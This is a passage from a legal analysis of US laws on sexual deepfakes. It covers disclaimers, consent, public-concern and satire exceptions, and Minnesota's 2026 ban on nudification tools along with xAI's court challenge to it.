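Minnesota's offense for intimate deepfakes, section 617.262, requires a realistic depiction that appears authentic, and has no clause on disclaimers. A defendant who labeled his picture could use the Eighth Circuit's reasoning about Kohls to argue that a labeled picture does not appear authentic. Minnesota's courts would not have to follow a federal court's reading of the state's election law, which is a different statute. They could also hold that the intimate-image law concerns how the picture looks, unlike the election law, which concerns what viewers believe. The legislature could settle whether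 a label is a defense by adding one sentence to the statute.

### Two test pictures

Suppose a man posts two images of a nurse he used to work with to a local Facebook group. One is a photorealistic AI-generated nude labeled "AI" in one corner. The other is a cartoon of her naked with an enormous head. Everyone in the group recognizes her in both.

| Wording of the law | Lifelike picture labeled "AI" | Cartoon |
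|---|---|---|
| Realistic depiction, with no disclaimer defense (California, New York) | Covered | Not covered |
| Realistic depiction, with no clause on disclaimers (Minnesota) | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Would appear authentic to a reasonable observer, with an exclusion for clear disclosure (Louisiana) | Depends on how clear the label is | Almost certainly not covered |
| Any sexual picture of an identifiable person (hypothetical) | Covered | Covered |

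The Louisiana result is uncertain because the label "AI" tells viewers very little. People use AI to sharpen and retouch real photographs, so a member of the group could think that the man had improved an authentic nude of her. A caption explaining that she never posed and that a computer invented the body would be much clearer. Hawaii tried to guarantee such clarity by prescribing the notice's content and size, but Park held the requirement unconstitutional. A legislature that wants a label to count should ask what a reasonable viewer would understand from it and let the speaker choose the words.

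The cartoon would embarrass the nurse, and if the man keeps sending her such drawings she may have a harassment claim. But nobody would mistake it for a photograph, and a law that covered it would also cover many political cartoons. The hypothetical statute in the last row would be very vulnerable to an overbreadth challenge.

Many pictures fall between these two and are harder to classify. Software can turn the lifelike nude into something like an oil painting or a frame of Japanese animation while keeping the nurse's face accurate. A heavy enough filter would take the picture outside the law under any of the realism tests, and some offenders will use one for that reason. Dropping the realism requirement would catch them, but the law would then also cover the cartoon.

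## Consent, public interest and satire

A person who posts an intimate image would have a good defense in almost every state if the person depicted had agreed to the posting. He would have a different defense if she were a senator and the image were a lifelike fake mocking her vote on an ethics bill. A legislature has to write both defenses into its statute, and wording that works for authentic images often fails for synthetic ones.

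### What the person depicted agreed to

A person can agree to pose for a photograph, to let someone alter it, and to let someone publish the result. Agreeing to one does not mean agreeing to the others. The neighbor in the Illinois case took her own nude photographs and sent them to one man, but she never agreed to let his former fiancée send them to his family. Katz's girlfriend had not agreed to be filmed.

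Consent to alteration is an issue only for synthetic images. A woman who posts a holiday snapshot on Instagram has consented to that photograph and its publication. If someone turns it into a nude and shares it, she has not consented to the alteration or to the publication of the new picture.

| Situation | Agreed to the photograph? | Agreed to the alteration? | Agreed to publication of the result? |
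|---|---|---|---|
| A man posts a private selfie that his former wife sent him | Yes | Does not apply | No |
| A student runs a classmate's yearbook portrait through a nudification tool and keeps the result | Yes | No | Does not apply |
| A couple make a fake of her together, and he posts it after they separate | Yes | Yes | No |
| A performer licenses her face for one film, and the producer reuses it in another | Yes | For the first film only | For the first film only |

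A disclosure offense should depend only on whether the person depicted agreed to that disclosure. If the statute says only "without consent", the man in the couple can argue that his former partner consented when they made the picture. The Take It Down Act avoids this by stating that agreeing to an image's creation, or sending it to someone, does not establish consent to its publication. A state could add that consent extends only to the audience and use the person accepted, which would cover the film producer.

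A person's consent to having their image altered matters when a law punishes making the picture or supplying the software. Minnesota's 2026 ban on nudification tools, for example, has no exception for people who consent.

If a woman lets her partner post a picture and withdraws her permission a year later, he committed no crime when he posted it. A civil right to have the picture removed deals with withdrawn consent better than a criminal law does.

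### Who has to prove consent

A legislature can make lack of consent an element of the offense, which prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt, or it can make consent a defense that the defendant must prove. The Supreme Court lets states require defendants to prove some defenses, but it is more suspicious of such requirements when the case concerns speech. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), California required veterans who claimed a property tax exemption to prove that they did not advocate overthrowing the government. The Court held that the state could not require this proof, because people who are unsure they can prove their speech is lawful will say less than the law allows.

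The laws that survived in Vermont, Illinois, Minnesota and Indiana all make lack of consent part of the offense. Prosecutors can usually prove lack of consent easily, since the victim can testify that she never agreed. They will struggle mainly when she refuses to appear in court or cannot be reached, as may happen with fakes of foreign celebrities.

Oral consent is harder to deal with because couples rarely sign anything. A defendant can invent a phone call in which the person depicted said yes, and the jury then has only his word against hers. The Texas rule avoids this dispute by requiring a signed agreement. California's civil law on fakes, section 1708.86, also requires one, written in plain language with a general description of the sexual material. The person depicted can usually cancel it within three business days.

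Those formalities suit a studio that hires a performer, but they are a poor rule for criminal cases. The state's interest is in protecting people from exposure they did not agree to. The Texas husband whose wife told him to send the picture caused no such harm, so he would have a strong as-applied challenge to a conviction.

A criminal statute should therefore accept any real consent and define it carefully. The Take It Down Act's definition is a good model. It requires an affirmative, conscious and voluntary authorization, free from force, fraud, duress, misrepresentation or coercion. A defendant could still invent a phone call in which the victim agreed, but jurors can compare that story with the couple's messages and the victim's reaction to finding the post. A legislature could still require businesses to have written agreements, with civil penalties for those that have none.

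### What the exceptions do

Exceptions matter most in facial challenges because they reduce the number of innocent people the law would punish. A court can answer a challenger's hypothetical case by pointing to an exception, as Minnesota's court did with the example of a photojournalist.

Legislatures wrote most of these exceptions for authentic images. Some need new wording for synthetic ones.

| Exception | Typical use with authentic images | What changes with synthetic images |
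|---|---|---|
| Police, courts and reports of abuse | A victim emails the picture to a detective | Very little, though it should also cover reports to schools |
| Medicine, science and education | A surgeon publishes photographs in a textbook | Researchers who test detection software may need it |
| Public or commercial nudity | A newspaper prints a picture of a naked protest | It should cover only the picture the person chose to release |
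| News and matters of public concern | A reporter publishes evidence of misconduct | The picture is evidence only that someone made a fake |
| Art | A gallery sells a book of nudes | A realism requirement already excludes most paintings and drawings |

The exception for public or commercial nudity is the most dangerous one to copy, because it could excuse someone who fabricates a sex scene from a model's published nudes. The Take It Down Act leaves room for that defense because, for adults, it covers a digital forgery only if the person did not voluntarily expose "what is depicted" in a public or commercial setting. A defendant could argue that the model had already exposed the body shown in the forgery. Limiting the exception to sharing the original picture would rule out this defense.

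Art is difficult for drafters because a realistic work can also be a serious one. *Drawing the Line* (Utset, 2018) considers what the case law on non-consensual pornography implies for Kanye West's 2016 video "Famous," which shows lifelike wax figures of celebrities, including Taylor Swift and Donald Trump, lying naked in one bed. A statute that defines the banned image by how it looks could cover the video, even though West used sculpture and a camera rather than AI. An exception for works of "serious" artistic value would probably protect West but not an amateur. The Supreme Court saw the same weakness in a similar exemption in *Stevens*.

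### A closed list or a general clause

Some legislatures, such as Indiana's, only list specific permitted uses. Others add an exception for any "matter of public concern" or "lawful public purpose". A closed list gives clearer notice, but no legislature can foresee every innocent use, and the listed terms can also be vague. If a statute exempts "news reporting", a court has to decide whether that includes a podcast or a resident who posts about local politics. Limiting the exception to established news organizations would be clearer, but it would give them more freedom of speech than everyone else.

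A general exception for speech on matters of public concern covers unforeseen cases, but defendants can object that nobody knows in advance what it means. In *Snyder v. Phelps*, the Supreme Court described such speech as relating to political, social or other concerns of the community, or as a subject of legitimate news interest. Judges consider the content, form and context of the speech. This test gives courts some guidance, but a teenager deciding whether to share a meme is unlikely to know it.

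The more serious problem is how judges apply the phrase to art. In *Drawing Trump Naked*, a January 2019 draft about the right of publicity, Thomas Kadri criticizes what he calls the educative theory of free speech, which protects a work only if it gives the public useful information. His main example is Illma Gore's 2016 painting of Trump nude with a tiny penis, for which Trump's lawyers threatened to sue her. Gore said she wanted to challenge the idea that a person's body defines their power or status, but a judge looking for information that voters need might find none in the painting. Kadri would protect anyone taking part in public discourse, whether or not the audience learns anything.

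He also warns that a test based on what already interests the public can leave the first person to raise an issue unprotected. The Supreme Court's wording in *City of San Diego v. Roe* (2004) raises this problem because it refers to what is of concern to the public "at the time of publication".

A legislature should probably combine the two approaches, with a short list of exempt routine uses and a general clause that expressly includes news, commentary, satire and art. The list would give doctors and victims certainty, and the general clause would protect uses the legislature did not foresee. Once a defendant points to some evidence that the clause applies, the state should have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that it does not.

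### Katie Hill's lawsuit

Katie Hill, a Democrat from California, resigned from the US House of Representatives in October 2019 after the conservative blog RedState and the Daily Mail published intimate pictures of her. Her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Media Will Be Alright* that Hill had shared them only with her husband, whom she was about to divorce. Hill sued him, the publishers, a RedState editor and a radio host under a California law that lets people sue over the distribution of their private nude images but exempts matters of public concern.

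The media defendants invoked California's anti-SLAPP statute, which targets "strategic lawsuits against public participation", meaning suits that punish people for speaking on public issues. The statute lets a defendant ask for early dismissal. Before she can obtain evidence from the other side, the plaintiff must then show that she would probably win.

Judge Yolanda Orozco dismissed former Rep. Katie Hill's claim against the Daily Mail on April 7, 2021 (Associated Press, *Judge tosses former Rep. Katie Hill's suit against tabloid*, 2021). She found that the public-concern exemption applied because the pictures bore on Hill's character and qualifications for office. They allegedly showed Hill with a campaign staffer with whom she was said to have had an affair, and appeared to show her using a drug that was then illegal (Gibson Dunn, *Recent Developments in California Anti-SLAPP Case Law,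 Summer 2021*, 2021).

Goldberg calls the pictures gratuitous and says they added no journalistic value to the articles. She has a point about the nudity, because a newspaper can report an affair without showing a politician's body. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), a case about an illegally recorded phone call, two justices approvingly cited a ruling that a sex tape of a famous actress and a rock star was not a matter of legitimate public concern. Her argument is weaker for the pictures as a whole, because they were evidence of conduct that voters might care about.

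A statute could have jurors decide whether publishing the intimate image itself served the public interest, as well as whether its topic did. But jurors would then be second-guessing editors, which courts dislike. A clearer rule would protect news reports that obscure the intimate parts, and other reports would fall under the general clause. Even that rule might have led to litigation here, because Goldberg says the Daily Mail pixelated its pictures only lightly.

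Orozco ordered Hill to pay the Daily Mail's publisher $104,747.75 in fees and costs, and she owed the winning defendants more than $200,000 in total. About $30,000 of that was for the radio host Joe Messina, who had only talked and written about the pictures. She owed it even though she had dropped her claim against him before the hearing. Goldberg argues that such awards deter people with valid claims. Messina's case also shows why states have these laws, since he was sued for commenting on a scandal about a member of Congress. A legislature could keep early dismissal but let the judge decide whether a plaintiff who appears in the pictures should pay the defendants' fees.

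Hill filed notices of appeal in June 2021, but Goldberg's essay implies that she did not pursue them. Other judges don't have to follow a trial court's order. Outcomes elsewhere may depend on the state's anti-SLAPP statute. Maine's statute, for example, used to protect only petitioning the government, according to the Reynolds Journalism Institute.

Orozco's reasoning would not help a tabloid that published a fake, because an invented picture of Hill with a staffer would not be evidence of an affair. A newspaper might have reason to report that someone was circulating the fake, but it could blur the body.

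### What *Hustler v. Falwell* protects

Hustler's story about Jerry Falwell and his mother copied a series of Campari advertisements in which celebrities talked about their "first time", meaning their first taste of the drink. The jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because no reasonable reader would take the story as fact, but awarded him damages for emotional distress.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that an "outrageousness" standard would let jurors punish a speaker because they disliked his views. He pointed to the long history of savage political cartoons and found no principled way to separate them from Hustler's parody. Public figures and officials cannot recover for emotional distress over such a publication unless it contains a false statement of fact and the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

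The ruling does not apply to private people such as the nurse, and it leaves room for liability when someone passes off a fabrication as fact. Rehnquist's examples were caricatures, which make their point by exaggeration, whereas a photorealistic nude may contain no exaggeration. But the parody in the case was very sexual, and nothing in the opinion suggests that parody loses protection for that reason.

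### South Park's naked president

In July 2025 the animated series South Park ended its season premiere with a mock public service announcement. A deepfaked Trump walks through a desert, undresses and collapses, and his tiny penis, which has eyes, endorses him. Trump had signed the Take It Down Act two months earlier. He had told Congress that he planned to use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online.

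In Techdirt's *Oh My God, TAKE IT DOWN Kills Parody*, law professor Jess Miers and law student Kerry Smith applied the act to the video. The act covers only online publication, so it probably did not apply to the broadcast, but the creators also put the video on YouTube and its own website. The video shows Trump's uncovered genitals, presumably without his consent. Miers and Smith think prosecutors could argue that a reasonable person would find it indistinguishable from reality, partly because cropped screenshots of the naked Trump circulate without the rest of the video.

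That argument is weak for the video, because the act's test is whether the depiction as a whole looks authentic, and a video of a talking penis does not. The argument is stronger against someone who posts one of the cropped screenshots.

If the video met the realism test, the case would depend on whether it involved a matter of public concern. When the person depicted is an adult, prosecutors must prove that "what is depicted" is not a matter of public concern, and a prosecutor who read that phrase literally could argue that the video depicts only a man's genitals. Miers and Smith reply that the video criticizes Trump's hold over his followers and the media, and that he made the size of his penis a campaign issue himself in 2016. A statute would protect satire better if the test were whether the publication, rather than what it depicts, concerned a public matter.

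Miers and Smith expect that South Park's creators would win, because they have Paramount's lawyers and the First Amendment behind them. They worry more about an anonymous Reddit user who makes something similar and cannot afford to fight a criminal charge. They also criticize the proposed NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on digital replicas, because it protects parody and satire only if the material isn't sexual. Under that rule, a lifelike video version of the Falwell parody might not be protected.

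### The argument that fakes silence women

The best-known satirical examples show powerful men, which makes sexual fakes look like a tool for mocking authority. Franks and Waldman (2019), in *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*, take the opposite view in the same issue of the *Maryland Law Review* as Kadri's article. They reject more speech as the remedy for harmful speech, because a woman cannot refute a lifelike picture of herself having sex by offering a better idea. Makers of fakes also turn her own speech against her, since they work from the photographs and videos she posted. She may respond by posting less or not at all, in which case the failure to regulate has limited her freedom to speak.

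Civil libertarians answer that governments have often used speech restrictions against minorities and dissidents. Franks and Waldman accept this history but say that powerful groups also benefit when the law does nothing, because they can harass others into silence. They compare the argument to refusing to criminalize rape because criminal law has long subjugated women.

There is strong evidence that sexual fakes mostly target women. A 2025 student note, *From Consent to Control*, says that women appear in virtually all posted deepfake pornography. There is less evidence that fakes drive women out of public life. The surveys that Franks and Waldman cite concern authentic images, and they do not count women who left politics or decided not to run. Hill is the most prominent example, but her pictures were authentic, and she was also facing a House ethics inquiry when she resigned. Goldberg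 said after the ruling, in remarks quoted by Law & Crime, that anyone entering public life should now fear that old nude images could circulate widely. A legislature that wants to rely on the interest in keeping women in public life should include candidates and officeholders among the victims it questions.

### A fake nude of a sitting senator

Suppose someone makes a photorealistic nude of a sitting senator. Each row of the table describes a different use of that picture.

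| How the maker uses the picture | Likely position under *Falwell* | General public-concern clause | Exemption for all pictures of officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts it as a leaked photograph | Not protected if he knew it was fake | Probably not exempt | Legal |
| Puts it in a satirical video about her politics | Protected | Exempt | Legal |
| Posts it on a pornography forum, labeled "AI", with no comment | Unsettled | Probably not exempt | Legal |

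The first use makes a damaging false claim about an identifiable person, and *Falwell* does not protect such claims when the speaker knows they are false. In *Garrison v. Louisiana* (1964), the Supreme Court required the same proof of knowing or reckless falsehood for criminal libel of officials. A prosecutor should therefore be ready to prove that the maker knew the picture was fake, even if the statute does not require it.

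A conviction for using an AI-generated nude image to mock a ruler, as in "The Emperor's New Clothes", would probably not survive free speech review. This form of satire is old, and a court would be reluctant to let the state decide how realistic the nudity may be.

The third use is the hardest. The maker can argue that the senator is a public figure and that his label prevents deception. The state can argue that he made no comment on her work and only exposed her as sexual entertainment. In *San Diego v. Roe*, the Court held that a police officer's sexually explicit videos of himself were not speech on a matter of public concern, even though he referred to his job in them. *Roe* concerned a public employer's power to fire someone, so it supports the state only by analogy. But a ban justified by sexual exposure avoids the defect in *Falwell*, where liability depended on jurors finding the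 speech outrageous. The state has the better argument, though no appellate court appears to have accepted it.

In a draft of his article, Kadri suggests that even public discourse needs a minimum of civility, because people who meet enough abuse stop taking part. He thinks this might justify liability for convincing sexual deepfakes, and the abstract of the published version also leaves room for a narrow interest in preventing certain uses of one's image. Post and Rothman, writing in the *Yale Law Journal*, would weigh a person's dignity against the speaker's interest and would protect public discourse differently from commodities. On that approach, a forum member who sells custom nudes of a senator has a weaker free speech claim than a satirist.

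Exempting all pictures of officials would be the simplest rule and would protect satire such as South Park, but it would leave women in the legislature unprotected against sexual fakes. A general exemption for satire and commentary is harder to apply, and people will abuse it by adding a political caption to an ordinary fake. The Supreme Court addressed a similar tactic when it remarked that a quotation from Voltaire on the flyleaf does not save an obscene book. A court could likewise ask whether the publication as a whole comments on the official, though it should give genuine satire the benefit of the doubt.

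Even a good clause does not stop an official from investigating a critic. Montana's regulator spent months investigating Bartel's mailers before accepting that they were satire. In Vermont, a judge had to block the attorney general's investigation of a satirical AI video about a Democratic candidate, as Charles (2026) reported in *Democrat AG Targeted a Content Creator for Bashing Leftist Candidate*. A legislature could reduce the risk by letting a defendant ask a judge to rule on the public-concern clause before trial, much as California's anti-SLAPP law does in civil cases. The Reddit user would still need a lawyer, but only for one hearing if the judge agreed with him.

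## Laws aimed at the tools and the platforms

The man who posted a lifelike fake nude of the nurse probably made it by uploading an ordinary photograph of her to a website whose software generated the fake. Most of the laws discussed so far would punish him, but not the company that ran the software or the social network that showed the picture to her neighbors. In 2026, Minnesota decided to penalize such software companies, and a federal duty for social networks to remove such pictures on request took effect. Neither kind of company usually knows that a particular picture exists, so these laws raise the question of how far the government may hold a business responsible for what its users make.

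### What Minnesota banned

In February 2026 three women told a committee of the Minnesota House that a man they knew and trusted had used AI to make sexual pictures of them and of dozens of others. Jessica Guistolise said he had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account. Megan Hurley had never taken or sent a nude picture of herself. She missed two months of work and went into debt while she recovered and helped find the other women. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) recounts their testimony. Most states lack this kind of evidence from adult victims. Of the 198 legislators who voted on the resulting bill, HF 1606, only one opposed it.

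The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* forbids anyone who "owns or controls" a website, app or other service to let users nudify pictures with it or to nudify pictures for them. To nudify a picture is to alter or generate it so that it shows an "intimate part" that did not appear in an original picture of an identifiable person. The result must be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to the person in the original. The chapter also forbids anyone to advertise or promote such a service.

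HF 1606 takes its definition of intimate parts from the state's criminal code on sexual assault, which lists the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. That list makes sense in a law against unwanted touching but fits poorly in a law about pictures, because a person in running shorts may show an inner thigh.

The ban does not apply if the service requires the user's "technical skill", which the law defines as a substantial use of individual technological or artistic skill and judgment by a human creator. This exempts someone who spends an evening altering a picture by hand. The law has no exception for consent, news, medicine or satire. It also has no state-of-mind requirement, so the service's owner is liable even if he forbade the use and tried to prevent it.

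The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for "each unlawful access, download, or use". At that maximum, 2,000 pictures could cost a company $1 billion. The person shown can also sue for up to three times her actual losses, plus punitive damages.

Suppose a man uploads a picture of himself in a suit to a general image editor and asks to see himself on a beach in swimming trunks. The new picture realistically shows his chest and inner thighs, which the original did not, and typing the request took no skill. Read literally, the law makes the editor's owner liable for up to $500,000, even though the only person in the picture asked for it.

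### The lawsuit so far

xAI, the Elon Musk company behind Grok, sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. Its image generator, Grok Imagine, makes pictures from typed requests and edits photographs that users upload. The company says that its policies already forbid users to nudify real people and that it has sued some who got around its filters.

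Two days after filing suit, xAI asked for a temporary restraining order. Judge Donovan Frank of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota denied the request in his July 31 *Order* (2026) because the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law. He set a hearing on a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continued.

The US Justice Department filed a statement of interest on August 18. According to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*, the department took no side on the injunction but agreed with much of xAI's criticism of the Minnesota law. It noted that federal law on these images requires knowledge, exempts matters of public concern and applies to adults only when they did not consent. To show how far the Minnesota law reaches, it gave the example of an AI picture of a shirtless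 man in a swimming pool. The department also has a policy reason to object, since the Trump administration wants a single national standard for AI.

Frank denied the preliminary injunction on September 4. He found that xAI's delay suggested it did not face irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later victory could not repair, and that the balance of harms "steeply" favored the state (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). He called the constitutional issues "complex" (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026) but did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026). xAI appealed the same day.

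On October 2 the Eighth Circuit blocked the law while it considers the appeal. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to a CBS Minnesota report that Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) summarizes. Judges deciding such requests normally consider the challenger's chance of winning, so the order may mean they saw merit in xAI's argument, but it does not commit them to that view. They may instead have thought a three-month delay was excusable, unlike the 16 months that counted against the challenge to Minnesota's election deepfake law.

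Neither court has ruled on the First Amendment question. The appeal appears to be pending as of early December 2026, with the law on hold.

### Whose speech is an AI image?

Minnesota's main defense is that xAI is not speaking. It argues that the law regulates whether a tool may have a certain feature, and that any speech belongs to the users who type the requests. xAI helped this argument by describing Grok Imagine's output in its complaint as images "that users create".

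The state relies on *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2024), in which a federal appeals court upheld the ban on breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. The court compared trafficking in lock-breaking tools to selling lock picks to people who want to burgle bookstores. Under this comparison, a tool is not speech just because people use it to get access to speech.

The comparison has a weakness, because breaking a digital lock is illegal whatever the film behind it shows, while a Minnesota official has to look at the picture to tell whether an image editor broke the law. Under *Reed*, the church sign case, that makes the law content-based. Minnesota answers that nudity is not inherently expressive, citing cases on nude dancing, but the state supreme courts that upheld laws on authentic images all treated nude pictures as speech. Minnesota also argues that the law treats politicians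 and pop stars alike, but that shows only that the law does not favor a viewpoint, and a law can be neutral on viewpoint and still be content-based.

Precedent also makes it hard to separate the tool from the speech. In *Brown*, the violent video game case, the Supreme Court wrote that it makes no difference whether a law applies to creating, distributing or consuming speech. In 1983 the Court struck down Minnesota's special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. Minnesota argues that case is different because the newspaper was itself a speaker. After *Chiles*, in which Colorado argued unsuccessfully that talk therapy was conduct, Minnesota will struggle to persuade judges that a ban defined by what a picture shows regulates only a product feature.

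It is less clear whether Grok's pictures are xAI's own speech. Nobody at the company decides to depict a particular woman. In *Moody*, Justice Barrett asked whether a platform that leaves its editorial decisions to an AI is still making choices that the First Amendment protects. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about the death of a teenager who had used a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech.

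Even if the pictures are not xAI's own speech, the company may be able to defend its users' rights, as the Florida judge let the chatbot company do. In *Virginia v. American Booksellers Association* (1988), the Supreme Court let booksellers raise their customers' rights against a law on displaying sexual material because the law applied directly to the sellers. Minnesota replies that xAI cannot speak for people it bans from its own service, an argument the state repeated in its motion to dismiss, according to MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026).

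That reply works when a user makes a fake nude of his coworker, because xAI says it wants to stop him too. But xAI shares the interest of a user who wants a picture of himself in swimming trunks, and the overbreadth challenge depends on pictures like that. xAI probably has the stronger argument here.

### How much lawful speech the ban covers

xAI's lawyer, Robert Dunn, complained at the August hearing that the state would punish the company "for allowing a user to nudify themselves". The state's brief answers several such examples, and the answers show how much the law covers.

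| Picture | Minnesota's answer | Difficulty with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Male politician as a shirtless strongman | A skilled person can make it in Photoshop, and the realism test excludes satire | The test asks whether the chest looks like his, even if nobody believes the scene |
| Fully clothed person shown in a Speedo | The law covers it because he did not choose to appear that way | The picture may reveal no more than a day at the pool would |
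| Adult who makes a nude of herself | She can take a nude photograph instead | She hurts nobody by using software |
| Woman photographed topless in public | The law does not cover it, because no software added the nudity | None |

Minnesota's most important answer is that parody can never meet the realism test, because by definition nobody takes it as fact. But the test in HF 1606 applies only to the body part. A viewer can know that a senator never wrestled a lion and still believe that the chest in the picture is his. A legislature that wants to protect satire therefore needs to write that protection into the law.

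The Photoshop answer also fits poorly with the state's account of the harm, because a skilled forger's fake humiliates the victim as much as one that took ten seconds. Minnesota's better reason for the exemption is scale, since few people have the skill or patience to make a fake by hand, whereas anyone with a phone can use an automatic tool. The line between manual and automatic tools will still be hard to apply, because Photoshop now has an AI feature that fills in part of a picture on request.

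Despite these examples, xAI will have difficulty meeting the *Moody* standard for a facial challenge. The company said that it suspended 50,000 accounts in 2026 and sent more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and that the reports led to 244 arrests. It gave no comparable figures for lawful pictures that the law would forbid. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office said in its first filing, *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion* (2026), that HF 1606 does not apply to the dinosaur coloring pages xAI had offered as an example of Grok Imagine's uses.

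Minnesota's brief, however, overstates the case for the law's valid applications. It cites *Casillas* for the claim that non-consensual sexual images are constitutionally unprotected, but the court in that case declined to accept that claim. It also treats fake sexual images of children as unprotected, although the Eighth Circuit held in *Anderson* that some morphed images are protected speech that the government may still punish. Minnesota may well be able to ban both kinds of image, but it has to justify doing so.

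Nobody has counted how often people use AI to put themselves or their friends in swimwear. xAI has the data and should produce them if it wants to win a facial challenge. Minnesota has asked the federal court to refer any doubt about what "intimate part" means to the state's supreme court. That court might read "breast" to exclude a man's chest, but it could hardly exclude the inner thigh, which the statute lists by name.

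### Liability without fault

The law's worst defect is probably that it has no state-of-mind requirement. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made it a crime for a bookseller to have an obscene book in his shop, whether or not he knew what was in it. A bookseller who is liable for books he has not read will sell only books he has read, so his customers lose access to lawful books too. An AI company that is liable for every picture its users manage to make has a similar incentive to refuse any request involving a real person's body.

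The Eighth Circuit, which is hearing xAI's appeal, applied the same reasoning in *Video Software Dealers Association v. Webster* (1992). Missouri had restricted the sale and rental of violent videos to minors without requiring dealers to know what the videos contained. The court struck down the law partly for that reason, and said that any law that chills protected speech must require knowledge. If the panel treats AI-generated pictures as speech, the state in xAI's case will have difficulty avoiding *Webster*.

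Minnesota can point out that HF 1606 imposes civil penalties, while *Smith* and *Counterman* were criminal cases. But the Supreme Court has also limited strict liability in civil cases. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), it let states choose the standard for defamation claims by private people as long as they did not impose liability without fault. A penalty of up to $500,000 per picture may also deter speech more than many criminal fines do.

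The state replies in its brief that xAI plainly knows what its users do, since it counts them, and "cannot play the proverbial ostrich". That is a good argument for holding xAI liable under a law that requires knowledge, but it does not justify a law that treats a company with excellent filters the same as one that sells undressing software.

A state could also compare the tool to a defective product, since manufacturers are often liable for injuries without proof of fault. Courts have resisted applying that rule to the content of publications. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher strictly liable after two people relied on its mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. An image editor is more like a machine than a book is, so a state could still argue that product liability should apply.

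### Harm before anyone shares the picture

xAI argues that the state has less restrictive options, including its own law on sharing intimate deepfakes and the federal Take It Down Act. Dunn suggested that Minnesota rewrite the ban to focus on consent and distribution and add a safe harbor for companies that act in good faith.

Minnesota answers that those laws help only after the picture exists. Someone has to find it, report it and identify a culprit a court can reach, and by one estimate in the legislative record, more than half of victims do not know who targeted them. The state's brief also cites an estimate that a prominent social media site's AI tool produced about 3 million photorealistic sexualized images in the 11 days after its launch.

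The state goes further and says the injury happens when the software makes the picture, even if nobody else ever sees it. No court has accepted that argument for images of adults. The decisions on authentic images concern disclosure, and *Stanley* protects much of what people keep at home. But *Stanley* does not protect sellers, so a business that makes pictures for customers has less protection than a person who keeps one at home. The state also notes that a service discloses the picture at least once, to the user who asked for it.

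A legislature can argue that easy-to-use tools lead to widespread sharing, and support that with testimony like Hurley's, without having to show that making an intimate image is harmful in itself. That evidence would justify a ban on making pictures of people who did not consent, but it gives the state no reason to stop a woman from making one of herself.

### Narrower laws on tools

The precedents Minnesota cites suggest how to write a better law, because most of them concerned tools designed or sold for a bad purpose. The state's brief compares nudification software to drug paraphernalia. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld an ordinance that required a license to sell items "designed or marketed" for use with illegal drugs. The federal rule on selling lock-breaking tools, which the court upheld in *Green*, applies to tools that are primarily designed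 for breaking locks, have little other commercial use, or are marketed for that purpose. The state also quotes *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a case about file-sharing software, to argue that suing every user may be impossible. But the Court held the companies in *Grokster* liable for promoting infringement, and HF 1606 does not require similar conduct.

A law limited to tools designed or marketed for nudification would cover sites that advertise with slogans like "Undress Any Girl You Want", which the Minnesota legislature heard about. A state defending the law would have strong facts, because such sites have few innocent uses. The law would miss a general image generator with poor filters, unless the company had promoted a feature for undressing people. Operators could also rename their sites "fashion editors", so courts would have to look at how a tool works as well as how it is advertised.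 California has taken roughly this approach with services whose primary purpose is making sexual deepfakes. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* reports that Texas has also legislated against the operators of nudification services.

A legislature could also hold a company liable if it knows its tool is making these pictures and fails to act. This meets the objection in *Smith* and *Webster*, but the legislature has to specify what the company must know. Every large AI company knows that some users misuse its product, so a law that required only this general knowledge would come close to strict liability again. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to hold platforms responsible for a terrorist attack merely because they knew that the group behind it used their services. A safer law would require knowledge of a particular user, or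 of a particular trick that gets past the filters, and give the company a fixed time to respond. It would do little about software that people have already downloaded, because the developer can no longer change it.

A reasonable-safeguards rule would excuse a company that had taken sensible precautions. Dunn proposed something close to this. The rule would apply to a careless general tool from the day of its release, before anyone complained. But it is vague, and a jury that has just seen a victim's picture may think no precaution was enough. A statute could list the main steps, such as refusing requests to undress people in uploaded photographs, testing the filters before release and fixing reported failures. Because of *Speiser*, the tax exemption case, it should also make the state prove that the safeguards were inadequate. Small developers may find the listed steps expensive.

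The table applies each approach to pictures of people who did not consent.

| Situation | HF 1606 | Designed or marketed for nudification | Knowledge plus failure to act | Reasonable safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site that sells an "undress" service | Liable | Liable | Liable once the operator knows of a user or picture | Liable |
| General image generator with good filters, which one user evades | Liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
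| Same generator, after the company ignores reports of the trick | Liable | Not liable | Liable | Probably liable |
| General generator released with no filters | Liable | Not liable, unless the company promoted this use | Not liable until it learns of a specific case | Liable |

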